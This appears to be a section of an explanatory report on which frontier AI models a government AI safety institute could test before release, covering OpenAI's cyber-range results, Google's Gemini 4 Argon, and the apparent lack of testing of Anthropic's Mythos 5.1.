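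AISI ran these tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, which normally requires the developer's cooperation, so OpenAI was almost certainly still giving the institute special access after the reversal. The results do not show whether AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before customers did. AISI also wrote that it expected to test other companies' models on the range, which suggests it had not yet tried Mythos 5.2 there. So the published work on Mythos 5.2 covers monitoring, and the clearest measurements of cyber ability, Washington's main worry, come from OpenAI's models.

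There is less evidence about Google. According to Narayan's statement, AISI had Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October, when Google was offering it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Even if those experts got the model first, AISI could still have found weaknesses before a wider launch. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, has sections on independent external testing for cybersecurity, for harmful manipulation, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the headings do not name the testers. As far as is publicly known, AISI had not published results for the model by early December.

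### Mythos 5.1

There is no public evidence that AISI tested Mythos 5.1, even after the reversal. The closest hint is in the two investigations into the July incident that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum, both compared Mythos 5 with newer models. These may include Mythos 5.1, but they could equally be Opus 5.5 or the public Fable 5.1, both of which AISI could use without special permission.

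By November, a late test of Mythos 5.1 would have been less useful because AISI had the successor with its safeguards off, and anything it found there was more useful to Anthropic than a report on the older model. But AISI could not recover the missing measurement of Mythos 5.1 from before 1 September, which would have shown how quickly these abilities were growing from one version to the next.
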